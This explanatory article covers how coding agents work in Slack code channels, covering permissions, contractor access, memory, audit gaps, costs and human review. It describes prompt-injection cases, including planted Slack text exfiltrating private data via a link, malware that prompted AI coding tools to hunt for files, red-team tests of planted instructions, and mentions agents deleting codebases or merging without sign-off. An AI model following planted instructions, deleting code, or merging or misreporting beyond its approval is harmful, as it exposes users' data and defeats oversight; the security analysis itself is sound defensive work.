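The entries under "What starts it" probably matter most to a team's daily work. When an agent waits for a mention, somebody has to notice a problem and think it worth handing over. Small bugs often don't get handed over, because the person who sees them is busy or assumes that someone else has dealt with them. In a channel that Devin watches, a complaint is enough to start it, without a mention.

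But people sometimes complain without asking for a change. Suppose someone in an engineering channel wonders whether the checkout step from the earlier example is still needed. Copilot would do nothing until somebody called it, and in the meantime the colleague in customer support might see the message and object. Devin might treat the same remark as a task and have a pull request ready before that colleague saw the message. Nobody would have to merge it, but the team would now be discussing a finished change, and they would have a reason to accept it because the work was already done.

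Cognition has partly allowed for this. Devin replies in the thread when it starts, takes account of what people write there while it works, and tags the code owner when it finishes. The code owner is the right person to judge the code but may know nothing about the client who depends on the checkout step. In August, Wang said he hoped Devin would later bring in product owners and people who had run into the same problem before, which would come closer to finding the colleague in customer support.

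Whether an agent volunteers also depends partly on settings. Claude Tag's ambient behavior is optional, and Cognition's demonstration took place in a channel set up for Devin to watch. OpenAI's @ChatGPT waits for a mention, but companies can configure the separate ChatGPT Agents app to respond automatically in public channels. A team could let an agent volunteer in the channel where people report small bugs, and require a mention in channels where people are still arguing about what to build.

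For many companies, the plans they already pay for will narrow the choice before these differences matter. A company on Copilot Business can try code channels without a new contract, once an administrator has changed the settings. A small firm whose programmers each pay for Claude Pro would have to move to a Team plan first, and a firm that uses only ChatGPT will probably have to keep working in threads for now.

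## What can an agent reach, and how could that access be misused?

Before a coding agent can fix anything, it needs access to Slack messages, the code repository and perhaps other tools, and somebody has to decide who may give it work. Different people often control these permissions. For example, a Slack administrator can approve an agent's app without controlling the repository. The combination of permissions matters more than any single one. An agent confined to one channel can still do serious harm if it can change the payment code and takes requests from all 300 people in that channel.

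### Messages, code and the people giving instructions

An agent can read the channel it works in. Jaime DeLanghe said on the podcast Chain of Thought that the agent may also have access to every public channel in the company, depending on how the company installed it. In a new code channel, she said, the agent starts with less because it takes its context from the conversation where someone made the request.

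Claude can read the full history only of channels it belongs to, but it can search all public channels by keyword. An Owner (Anthropic's name for someone with full control of a company's Claude account) can limit the search to channels Claude has joined, but Anthropic provides no setting to turn it off. Claude doesn't search private channels. The best outside evidence on that limit is *Inside Claude Tag*, a set of hands-on tests published by Pluto Security in July 2026. In the tests, Claude would not summarize a private channel when asked from outside it, even if the person asking was a member.

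According to Anthropic, the Claude app gets no access to code when a Slack administrator installs it, because installation doesn't include credentials for GitHub, Google Drive or a data warehouse. An Owner or a delegated administrator adds those separately, on Anthropic's side.

By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace, even without a Claude account, can give Claude work in the channels it has joined. Automatic replies are also on by default, so Claude may respond to a message that nobody addressed to it. Copilot is stricter by default because each user has to link a GitHub account first. Anthropic has no setting for choosing who can instruct Claude in a particular channel, but a company can restrict access across the workspace or watch who joins the channel.

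### Slack's promise to the IT department

Steigman and Bowman write that Slack Code inherits Slack's existing permissions, so "IT doesn't need to configure or audit anything new". Salesforce also promises "no new infrastructure or identities to manage".

This is mostly right for Slack's own part of the system. A code channel can be public or private, like any other channel. Slack also protects messages to agents the same way as other messages, with customer-managed encryption keys, software that looks for sensitive data such as card numbers, and interfaces that let compliance teams export conversations.

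It is wrong about the rest, at least for a company starting from nothing. To set up Claude Tag, an administrator pairs it with the Slack workspace, connects the company's tools, sets a monthly spending limit and tests Claude in a private channel. Connecting the tools takes the longest because the company has to create an account for Claude in each service, decide what that account may do and choose the channels where Claude can use it. GitHub Copilot requires only a policy change and the Slack app, presumably because GitHub's customers already manage their code permissions there.

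Salesforce's remark about identities is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic's design depends on giving Claude new accounts and Salesforce advertises in the same announcement that an agent can join a team in Slack "with its own identity".

More charitably, Slack may have meant only code channels. A company that set up Claude Tag in June has already done most of the setup, and code channels may need little more. Even this is hard to confirm, because Anthropic doesn't mention code channels in its guides to restricting Claude and setting its access by channel.

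Tenable, another security company, points out that how a company configures its Slack channels is now part of its access control. Someone who joins the wrong channel may now be able to use the tools connected to it, as well as read its messages. IT departments that have been relaxed about who joins which channel therefore have something new to audit.

Some existing controls could also cover less than administrators expect. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* describes an Enterprise setting that keeps AI out of chosen channels. The setting applies to search answers, canvas content and responses from Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, but Slack doesn't mention partner agents such as Claude. An administrator who has used it to protect the legal team's channel should still block Claude there separately, which Anthropic allows by channel name.

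### Whose permissions does the agent use?

An agent can use the account of the person who asks. If an engineer can open a repository, so can the agent while it works for that engineer, and the logs show the engineer's name. This suits one person with one assistant but works badly in a code channel where an engineer, a designer and a marketer all steer the same session, because it isn't clear whose permissions should apply. Jobs that run overnight also depend on somebody's login. Glean, which offers agents of its own, warns that such jobs can fail silently when the login expires.

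The alternative is to give the agent its own accounts. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues for this in shared channels. Claude posts in Slack under the app's name, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and reaches a data warehouse through an account that an administrator created for it. It doesn't use anyone's personal credentials, so colleagues can't use a shared channel to open someone's private documents. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, credits the design with giving every action an owner whose access the company can revoke.

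But Claude's access then depends on the channel rather than on the requester's own permissions, so everyone who can instruct it there gets the same access.

Administrators set that access with bundles, which are collections of credentials, repositories and instructions. They can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. According to Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*, a channel gets its own bundles plus everything attached above it, so a channel-level bundle can add repositories but can't remove any. But if two bundles contain a key for the same service, Claude uses only the key from the more narrowly attached bundle, even if that key fails. A company could therefore give Claude read-only access to its data warehouse by default and write access only in the data team's private channel.

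The instructions in a bundle are a weak control. An administrator could write that Claude must never touch the billing code, but Anthropic describes such instructions as guidance and advises companies to block actions through access settings.

In one-to-one direct messages, Claude normally runs on the person's own Claude account, with the tools that person has connected. It can work only with repositories connected to that account, though its pull requests still name the Claude GitHub App as the author. Someone who gives Claude a task in a channel can now also let it use their personal connections for that task. That part of the work runs with their permissions and under their name, and Claude doesn't use those connections for anyone else's requests in the thread.

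Copilot seems to mix the two arrangements. GitHub attributes Copilot's issues and pull requests to an app identity, so reviewers can see that an agent did the work. It also limits Copilot to existing permissions and has users link their own accounts. GitHub doesn't specify in its announcement whether it checks the person's permissions, the app's or both, though the account linking suggests that the person's count.

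Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* criticizes Claude's accounts for remaining valid between tasks, when an attacker could misuse them. Curity, which works on identity security, would prefer access that expires when each task ends. Anthropic partly addresses this with an option called federated agent access, where Claude proves its identity to a company's systems with a short-lived token instead of a stored credential. Anthropic also plans to let Claude act only when both the channel and the person asking have permission, which would remove most of the problem in the next example.

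### A contractor and a repository they cannot open

Suppose a company hires a contractor to redesign its checkout page and adds them to the #checkout channel in Slack. The company has attached its pricing repository to that channel so that Claude can fix bugs. The contractor has no access to the repository on GitHub, but they can ask Claude in the channel how the company decides which customers get a discount, and Claude can read the code and explain.

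The contractor could then ask about unreleased features or a programmer's comments on a difficult client, and ask to see the relevant files. If Claude's account can also write to the repository, they could ask for a change and get a pull request. They wouldn't need to trick Claude to do any of this. Anthropic says that a channel member without access to a repository can have Claude read it if the channel has permission, and calls this "unusual" but necessary for agents that work with whole teams.

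Anthropic's remedy is to scope each channel to its least-privileged member, which means attaching only what everyone in the channel may see. This is the right rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the same post's advice that teams get the most from Claude when they give it generous access from the start. In a channel of 300 people, the least-privileged member may be entitled to very little. Membership also changes, and #checkout may have been safe until the contractor joined it.

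Other settings help, depending on what kind of Slack account the contractor has.

| Contractor's account | Can they use Claude to read the repository by default? | Setting that stops them asking |
|---|---|---|
| Slack guest | No; Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes a guest | Keep the guest setting on "Restrict" |
| Account at another company, in a channel the two companies share | No; Claude doesn't answer there | Keep the same setting on "Restrict" |
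| Full member, with the company on Claude's Team plan | Yes | Turn on "Restrict to your organization" and don't give the contractor a Claude account there |
| Full member, with the company on Claude's Enterprise plan | Yes | Turn on "Restrict to roles with Claude Tag access" and give the contractor a custom role without it |

Slack's general guide to agents rules out their use by guests, but Anthropic has a "Channel only" setting under which guests can give Claude work. This setting removes any repository inherited from the workspace, but guests can still have Claude use a repository attached directly to the channel. With "Channel only" on in #checkout, the contractor could therefore still ask about the pricing code.

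The Enterprise role setting can also fail to restrict someone, because every built-in role includes permission to use Claude, and a person in several groups keeps access if any of their roles grants it. If an administrator turns on the restriction but leaves the contractor with the standard User role, the contractor can still use Claude.

Even a correctly restricted contractor can read what Claude posts for other people. If an engineer asks Claude about discounts in #checkout, the contractor sees the answer. To prevent that, the company has to remove the repository from the channel and use it in a private channel that the contractor can't join. It should also check whether the whole workspace has access to the repository. If so, removing it from #checkout has no effect, and a full member without a Claude account might also reach it by direct message. Anthropic now lets such members message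 Claude for up to seven days at the company's expense, with the access that a new channel of theirs would have. The table's restrictions for full members also block this direct-message access.

Copilot might refuse the contractor's question if GitHub checks the linked account, but it would still answer an engineer's question where the contractor could read the answer. Any agent in a code channel can expose code in the same way, since everyone who joins can inspect the diff. If the agent opens a public code channel for work on a restricted repository, anyone in the company can read any code it shows there.

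Anthropic doesn't say whether a code channel that Claude opens from #checkout gets the access of #checkout or only that of the workspace. The new channel's name could also affect its access, because companies can attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern. A rule for names beginning with "bug-" might cover Slack's sample code channel, #bug-button-darkmode. An administrator can check by opening a code channel from a test channel and asking Claude which repositories it can reach.

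### Instructions hidden in ordinary material

The contractor makes the request to Claude openly, but in a prompt injection, an attacker hides the request in something the agent reads. Anthropic defines prompt injection as inserting malicious text to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text. A person can easily tell a colleague's request from a sentence in a customer's email, but the model has to work out the difference.

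A busy Slack channel holds a lot of text from outside the company, because people paste in complaints and error logs, upload files and link to web pages. A code channel passes much of this text to an agent that can change code. A support worker who pastes in a complaint about the checkout page may not notice that it contains a line meant for AI systems, but the agent will read that line. The harm depends on what else the agent can reach and where it can send information.

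In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that text planted in a public channel could influence Slack AI, Slack's own assistant. When another user asked the assistant a question, the planted text could make it put information from that user's private channels into a link that would send the information to the attacker if clicked. Slack deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. That assistant could only search and answer questions, whereas today's coding agents can also open pull requests.

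*Claude Code in Slack*, the documentation for the coding agent that Anthropic brought to Slack in December 2025, warned that Claude might follow directions in other people's messages. It advised using Claude only in trusted conversations, which is hard to do in a channel meant for customers' bug reports.

Pluto Security's tests suggest that Claude Tag resists planted instructions fairly well. The testers put harmless instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and a repository's documents, then asked Claude for something ordinary, such as a summary. Claude refused to follow the planted instructions in every case and pointed them out. When Claude reads a channel's history, the software labels the messages as untrusted and adds an instruction to treat them as data.

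In one test with no obvious injection, the testers wrote a bug-report template that asked for technical details about the agent's working environment, then had Claude run some failing tests and report the bug. Claude filed the report but left those details out. It also refused instructions planted in a project settings file that it loads automatically, although it followed a harmless formatting rule from the same kind of file.

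Pluto sells security for workplace AI, so it has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, which makes these good results more believable. But the testers tried only a limited set of attacks, and a model can respond differently to the same text on another day. They advise companies to assume that an attack will eventually work and to limit what it could achieve. Companies also can't infer much from these results about Copilot, Devin or Vercel's agent, which Pluto did not test.

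The second defense is to limit where the agent can send data. Claude works in a sandbox that holds none of the company's credentials. Its requests to outside services go through a checkpoint, which adds the right credential and blocks destinations that the company hasn't allowed. Pluto's testers asked Claude to contact a server that wasn't allowed and to read a web page there, and the checkpoint blocked both requests. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new setups can reach a standard list of developer sites by default, so a cautious company may want to restrict that access.

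This wouldn't stop an agent from putting secrets into a service it is allowed to use. GitHub traffic goes through a separate checkpoint, and an agent with permission to create issues could copy private information into one that more people can see. The best protection is to give the agent's account little access. Anthropic also blocks Claude from changing GitHub Actions, the automated jobs that test and release code, with no setting to lift the block.

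A restriction on who may instruct Claude applies only to messages that people send themselves, so Claude can still reply to an automated post that mentions it. Pluto found in July that Claude ignored such posts, so Anthropic may have changed this since. A company whose website form forwards customers' complaints to Slack should check that customers can't use the form to mention Claude.

Attackers have already used people's own AI tools against them. In August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. Once installed, the malware prompted any AI coding tools it found on the victim's computer to search for files worth stealing. It also gathered tokens and keys with ordinary code, so it did not depend on the AI tools.

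### What Claude remembers and what it keeps doing

Information can also leak without an attacker. Claude's notes from public channels are available across the workspace. Pluto's testers had Claude save a fact in one public channel, and someone who had never belonged to that channel then got it word for word in another, with a link to the original message. Claude later brought up the fact when answering a question that hadn't mentioned it.

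If #checkout is public and Claude has saved a note about how discounts work, removing access to the pricing repository doesn't delete the note. A false note could also spread, and people might trust it because it seems to come from the team's shared knowledge.

Private channels are the main defense, because in the tests, what Claude saved in one did not turn up in public channels. Claude also declined to save what the testers described as an access code. Owners can read and delete the memory files, and anyone in a channel can tell Claude to forget something.

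Scheduled jobs, which Anthropic calls routines, need similar attention. Pluto's testers set up a daily job with one sentence and without approval. A routine uses the channel's access and keeps running after its creator leaves the company, but it stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. Owners can review all routines on one page, and anyone in a channel can ask Claude to list or disable that channel's routines. The page now shows who created each routine, which it did not do in July.

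### Finding out who asked for what

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June, it said administrators could view a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. But Anthropic now tells administrators that "there is no per-action log of every task and who asked."

An investigator has to work out what happened from several records. For a code change, the pull request shows the Claude GitHub App as its author and links to the Slack thread where the work began. In a data warehouse, the log shows Claude's account, and the investigator has to find the matching request in Slack. On the Enterprise plan, a company with access to Anthropic's Compliance API can also read session transcripts, which include the agent's tool use. The Team plan doesn't offer this.

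Anthropic also provides an hourly export of Claude's network requests, but it leaves out GitHub traffic, so it is a poor record of code changes. When Pluto's testers had Claude create a GitHub issue, they found no trace of it in the export. Anthropic now calls the export "best effort" and warns that a missing entry doesn't prove Claude made no request. Slack's own log has a smaller gap. When someone brings Claude into a public channel by clicking a suggestion, the log records that Claude joined but not who clicked.

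Steigman and Bowman compare an archived code channel to an audit log, though an incomplete one, because it holds only what people and the agent posted there. Other systems may record only the agent's account, so the channel can be the easiest place to find out who made a request. This is an advantage over a private session and a good reason to keep old code channels.

Claude Tag also keeps its own copy of the work. Anthropic warns that deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it. If someone pastes a password into a code channel by mistake, they should change the password as well as delete the message.

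Anthropic keeps transcripts indefinitely unless the customer deletes them or has set a retention period. Only Enterprise customers can have Claude Tag delete inactive sessions automatically, after at least 30 days. Archiving a Slack channel doesn't delete the data Anthropic holds, so a code channel's transcript presumably remains after the channel ends automatically. An Owner can delete all of a channel's data at once if the settings offer that option, but has no button to delete a single thread's transcript. Pluto notes that Claude Tag isn't available to organizations whose agreement with Anthropic prohibits data retention.

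### Limiting the bill

An agent that takes requests from everyone can also become expensive, through either misuse or heavy use. Claude declines work that would exceed the spending limit for the company or the channel, but companies can't cap what one person spends in channels. GitHub customers can control Copilot's costs with the budgets they already use for its cloud agent.

Channel spending limits may work less well with code channels, because each job gets a new channel. If Claude Tag treats a code channel like any other, every job starts with the full default limit. With a $50 default, twenty jobs could cost up to $1,000 without any of them exceeding its limit, so the company should set the overall limit first.

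## How well can a team steer and check an agent's work?

A team in a code channel can check an agent's work by watching it as it works, steering it with messages, trying a preview of the result, and approving the change before it merges. Slack describes all of this as keeping people in control, but each check reveals different mistakes, so a team that does three of the four well can still ship a serious fault.

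### A receipt page that looks right

Suppose a product manager at an online shop asks an agent to add a "View receipt" button to the order history page. The agent opens a code channel, builds the page and posts an HTML preview. A designer asks for a larger button, and someone from marketing wants the shop's logo at the top. The agent makes both changes, and everyone likes the result.

Each receipt has its own web address, which ends in a number such as 1041. When a customer opens the address, the server checks that they have signed in, finds receipt 1041 and sends it. The server doesn't check that the receipt belongs to them, so anyone with an account can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. Security specialists call this fault broken access control.

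The HTML preview can't reveal the fault, because it may contain only a sample receipt with no customer records behind it. Even on a running test copy of the shop, a colleague who signs in and clicks the button sees their own receipt, which is correct. They would have to enter another customer's number to find the fault, and someone judging the size of a button has no reason to try that.

The error in the diff is a missing condition. In plain English, the agent wrote "find the receipt with this number" when it needed "find the receipt with this number that belongs to this customer". Nothing in the diff marks the omission, so a reviewer has to know that the condition should be there. An engineer who has worked on customer accounts would probably look for it, but the designer could read the same line and see nothing wrong.

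People could also catch the fault earlier. If the agent posts a plan to look up receipts by number, an engineer reading along might ask how it will check ownership. A colleague who can't read code could ask whether customers can open each other's receipts. The agent would then have a reason to check, and to write a test that signs in as one customer and requests another's receipt.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Who could catch the receipt fault this way |
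|---|---|---|
| Watching the plan and progress messages | A wrong assumption, work in the wrong part of the codebase, a job that has outgrown the request | An engineer who sees that the agent will look up receipts by number alone |
| Steering with questions and corrections | A misunderstanding, or a requirement that nobody had mentioned | Anyone who asks whether customers can open each other's receipts |
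| Previewing the result | Bad layout, confusing wording, a step that visibly fails | A tester who tries another customer's number on a running copy |
| Approving the final diff | Faults in the code, missing tests, unrelated edits | An engineer who notices the missing condition |

Hernandez describes a similar division of labor for developers. A designer reviews the preview, an engineer opens the diff, and a product manager adds something a customer said. This is sensible, but only the engineer is looking at the diff, where the receipt fault lies. If the engineer is busy, the other two can finish the session happy with a page that still has the fault.

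Automated tests may not help either, if the agent that forgot about ownership also wrote the tests.

### Watching only works if someone is there

Slack's argument for open work depends heavily on teammates watching the agent. Steigman and Bowman write that teammates can "flag a constraint before the agent runs with it". To do that, someone has to read the plan before the agent acts on it, which on a small job may be within a few minutes of the agent posting it. A colleague who opens the channel after lunch may find a finished page and a long history. Watching therefore suits jobs that last hours better than the quick fixes that Slack often advertises.

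People also have to be willing to let others watch. According to Anthropic's interview with DeLanghe, once a company has put its sensitive material in private channels, people still use direct messages mainly because they are uncomfortable showing unfinished work. She advises teams to welcome rough drafts and half-formed questions in the open. Otherwise, people may work out an idea privately with an agent and open a code channel only when it looks presentable. By then, the agent may already have built on a wrong assumption.

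Someone watching in the channel with a stop button might prevent damage that a reviewer at the end of the job would catch too late. An agent with access to live systems can do damage long before anyone proposes a merge, and *Slack Has (of Course) Launched a Vibe Coding Tool* (Wright, 2026) mentions cases in which agents deleted codebases. Limits on what the agent's account can delete would protect the company better than a stop button.

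### When two colleagues tell the agent different things

GitHub promises that anyone who joins a code channel can redirect Copilot. Neither Slack nor its partners appear to have published a rule for which instruction an agent follows when team members give conflicting ones.

Suppose the product manager wants receipt pages to open without a sign-in so that customers can forward them to an accountant, while the engineering lead wants every receipt behind a sign-in. Both write to the agent within a minute. It could stop and ask, follow the later message, or try to satisfy both with a long secret link that opens without a password. The link might be a good compromise, but it might also let receipts leak. If the agent reports only that it has finished, each colleague could assume that it followed their instruction.

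Bronsdon asked DeLanghe about this problem on Chain of Thought in September 2026, and she answered that "culture actually becomes really critical". In Slack's own sessions, she trusts the lead engineer to steer the agent on code quality, security and failed tests. The designer contributes on design, and DeLanghe contributes on many things. She said this works when people respect each other's expertise and aren't too attached to their own ideas.

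She also argued that people who disagree should work it out in the same session, because they will eventually converge even if they steer the agent in different directions at first. If each of them works with a separate agent, they may do a lot of conflicting work and have to reconcile it later. She compared this to keeping code on a branch for too long before merging it.

She is probably right about disagreements that people can see. The product manager and the engineering lead can settle the sign-in question in a few messages, but if each used a private agent, they might end up with incompatible pages. Her evidence, though, is her own experience at a company where product managers, engineers and designers already worked closely together, and she said other teams may need cultural changes first. If a team has a domineering manager, its members could quickly agree to a bad decision because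 the manager favors it.

The agent may also have no information about the team's culture. Everyone on the team might understand that the engineering lead has the final say on security, while the agent has only two messages from two colleagues, with nothing to show whose decision is final.

Research on this question is recent. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that language models are poorly prepared to work with several users because their training mostly treats a conversation as having one user. The chat interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into one user's turn with names attached.

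Researchers tested 26 models with simulated colleagues who had job titles and authority levels from 1 to 10. The model had to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. In one example, a chief executive tells the model to halt development of a new AI system and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The researchers scored the choice with F1, which penalizes a model both for accepting requests it should refuse and for refusing requests it should accept.

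The best models chose well, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 97.3 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scoring 96.9. But nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The open-weight GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

These scores may overstate how well the models would do in code channels. The test gave each model everyone's rank and presented all the requests at once, but in a code channel, instructions arrive over hours and nobody supplies a ranking. Another of the tests, which asked the model to schedule a meeting, is closer to a code channel because participants might reveal their constraints gradually. GLM-5.3 did best but still failed in about a fifth of cases. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when people disclosed their full availability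 and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. Larger groups also made scheduling harder.

Rank would be a poor way to settle many coding disagreements. A vice president of product outranks an engineer but usually shouldn't overrule them on who can read a receipt. Yang and colleagues warn that the fixed hierarchy in their benchmark is not a recommendation. DeLanghe's approach, which gives authority to the people with the relevant expertise, makes more sense for software but is harder to write down as a rule.

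*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes putting a layer of software around a shared agent, with a fixed profile for each user and rules based on privacy policy and the organization's hierarchy. Slack has not announced anything like this for code channels. For now, a team can begin a session by telling the agent that the engineering lead decides security questions, that the designer decides layout, and that it should stop and ask if two instructions conflict. This message is only guidance, though the agent will probably follow it most of the time.

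### Is sign-off a rule or a custom?

Slack's promises about approval vary in strength. Its product page has the heading "Nothing ships without your sign-off". Slack's spokesperson Gianna Dimick told Wright that Slack Code "requires" human sign-off on high-stakes actions such as merging code to production. In the launch post, Steigman and Bowman write only that high-stakes changes "can route to a person for a fast approval", which could also describe a product where approval is optional.

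In its user guide, Slack says that everyone in the channel can approve the agent's output, but doesn't explain how to require approval or choose who must give it.

The wording matters because merging happens in the repository, outside Slack. If a company lets the agent's account merge without an approval, nothing Slack has published suggests the code channel would stop the merge. Slack may privately require its partners' agents to ask first, which would make Dimick's statement accurate, but customers would still have to trust a safeguard in each partner's software.

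Slack's Halloween demonstration fits either reading. In GoTranscript's transcript, the engineering lead is there to confirm "a reasonable technical approach", but Steigman, who works in product management, would have merged the change. A person would have signed off, as the product page promises, but that person doesn't have to be the one who read the code.

Salesforce writes that the agent packages its work for "an expert" to sign off in the channel. That would be a stronger safeguard than sign-off by whoever happens to be there, but neither company explains how the agent would know who the expert is. For the receipt page, an agent might reasonably ask the product manager who requested it, who would approve the page if it looked right.

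A company that wants rules for merging code has to set them in the repository. Administrators can commonly require passing tests and a certain number of approvals before anyone merges. They can also turn on GitHub's additional approval requirement for Copilot's pull requests, which would presumably then need two approvals if the company normally requires one.

The product manager requested the receipt page and steered the work, but Copilot is the author of the pull request. Depending on the repository's other rules, the product manager might therefore count as an independent reviewer of their own idea. Asking for another approval makes it more likely that someone else reads the diff, although it doesn't ensure that this person is an engineer or reads it carefully.

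GitHub's option is voluntary and covers only Copilot, so a team that also uses Claude or Devin needs a general rule for those agents' pull requests. Administrators can test their settings by having an agent open a harmless pull request, such as a typo fix, and then telling it to merge without waiting for approval. If the merge succeeds, the settings don't enforce sign-off in that repository. If the agent declines to try, administrators still need to check the settings, because another agent might attempt the merge.

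### Wang expects automatic merges

At the press briefing before the launch, Jeff Wang of Cognition, one of Slack's partners, said of merges, "I suspect maybe in the next year it's just going to go through automatically". Nuñez, who reported the remark, noted that a person still has to approve every merge today. Wang had just been talking about toil, such as fixing bugs, security holes and the systems that build and test code, and he expects people to keep the work that requires creativity, planning and business logic. It isn't clear whether he meant all merges or only routine ones.

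Wang's prediction is plausible for small changes, though he hedged it twice and sells an agent that would benefit if it came true. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has already overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. If one agent writes a change and another reviews it, a person who then approves it without reading the code adds little.

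Whether automatic merging is safe depends on which changes a company allows it for. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, the worst outcome is another spelling mistake. The receipt page also looks like a small change, with one button and one new page, but it reads customers' private records. A limit on the number of changed lines might not stop it from merging automatically, but a rule that an engineer must always review code that reads customer data would, if someone had marked that code in advance.

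The prediction also fits poorly with the promise that "Nothing ships without your sign-off". If Wang is right, some of Slack's customers could be deciding for themselves by August 2027 whether to keep requiring that sign-off.

### Does visibility expose bad code?

Slack wants people who can't program to start coding tasks, which could leave companies with a lot of bad software. Nuñez asked Slack's executives about this risk of "AI slop", meaning output that looks plausible but is poorly conceived. They answered that visibility is the remedy, which is Slack's usual argument for open work. Abdullahi pointed out that visible code isn't necessarily good code.

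Visibility should help with some kinds of slop, because any colleague can point out that a feature is pointless or that another team is already building it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research by Ehsani and colleagues, who examined agents' rejected pull requests by hand and found that most of the rejections came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. A code channel could prevent some of the duplicates, since a colleague might notice one before the agent had written much. It might also reduce abandonment, because a reviewer tagged by a teammate is less likely to drop a review than a stranger online. Failed builds don't require a channel, since tests already catch them.

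The receipt fault is different, because more viewers help only if one of them can recognize it. Twenty people from marketing could join the channel without making it much more likely that someone catches the fault. Slack Code may even leave fewer qualified reviewers per request, since it lets many more people request changes without adding anyone who can judge a diff.

Public software projects offer a rough test of Slack's argument. Anyone can read their code, so the changes agents make there are more visible than anything in a company's Slack. Much of the recent research uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests, with detailed records for 33,596 from projects that have at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like.

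Making an agent's work visible didn't guarantee that anyone paid attention to it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts from 11,048 closed pull requests in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. Of these, 1,249, or about one in nine, had no comment from a person, though someone may still have read some of them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also counts pull requests without comments as unreviewed, but its researchers acknowledge that someone could have read the code and approved it without commenting.

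*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the others. When people took part, they often steered or supervised the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. Slack Code makes that kind of participation easier. An engineer who has spent an hour telling an agent how to build the receipt page may feel that they have already reviewed it, even though they may have accepted its way of looking up receipts forty minutes earlier and not thought about it since. Someone who took no part in the session would be a better choice to approve the diff.

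The comparison is limited because most people who can read a public project are strangers with no duty to check it, whereas colleagues have to work with the resulting code and can join before there is a pull request. A code channel may well attract better attention than these projects did. Slack has not published figures that would show whether it does, such as how many faults teams find after merging work from code channels compared with private sessions.

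People may also write better requests when colleagues can see them, and GitHub suggests that developers will learn from each other's prompts. This could improve the code before anyone reviews it. The benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it either.

### How good is the code that reviewers receive?

Researchers have more evidence about what happened to agents' pull requests than about the faults in them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that projects in AIDev accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests created with Claude Code with human ones from the same authors and projects, and also found that fewer of the Claude Code ones merged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites another study in which the dominant problem among rejected pull requests with review comments was functional failure, meaning that the code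 didn't do its job.

Maintainers merged 6,774 of the 11,048 closed pull requests in the set, or 61%. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of security. Rejections include duplicates and abandoned work, and a merged pull request can still contain a fault like the one in the receipt page if the reviewer missed it.

Much of this evidence is also dated. One AIDev study covers January to July 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of the 33,596 pull requests with detailed records, while Claude Code wrote only 459 and Vercel's agent doesn't appear. For a company choosing an agent in December 2026, these figures are a poor basis for predicting how many of the agent's pull requests will be good.

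### Do reviewers stop looking?

Reviewers may change more slowly than the agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to test whether people become less careful as they review more agent-written code. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

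The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. These rates look low because reviewers on GitHub can also leave comments without approving or requesting changes. The change was larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, with approvals rising from 27.9% to 42.4% and formal requests for changes falling from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

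The researchers checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals. The pull requests had not become smaller. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, so the trend doesn't seem to come only from newer versions of the agents. Reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone, either. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' work about ten percentage points more often, while approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%.

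Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, with reviewers starting to approve changes by reflex after seeing many acceptable ones. The study did not directly measure code quality, so they concede that reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

Their main evidence for habit is weaker than it looks. The reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments, which the researchers interpret as less inspection. But approving a change usually takes less explanation than asking for corrections, so comments would fall even if everyone read just as carefully. Reviewers whose approval rate stayed about the same did not comment less. A study would be more convincing if it planted known faults in agents' pull requests and counted how many reviewers found them.

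About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. Among the partners in Slack Code, approval rose clearly for Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points. It rose 3.8 points for Devin, which could be chance.

Even so, the results are a reasonable warning for code channels. A product manager will probably tag the same helpful engineer again, and that engineer may soon be reviewing most of the team's agent work. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having a second person check when one reviewer approves many changes in a row, and showing reviewers how their approval rates compare with the faults found later. A team can rotate reviewers in Slack by tagging different people.

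### More work for the same reviewers

Habit and workload are hard to separate. In the same study, the typical wait between opening a pull request and getting a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That wait includes time in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that people read more slowly or more carefully. Reviewers may just have had more to do.

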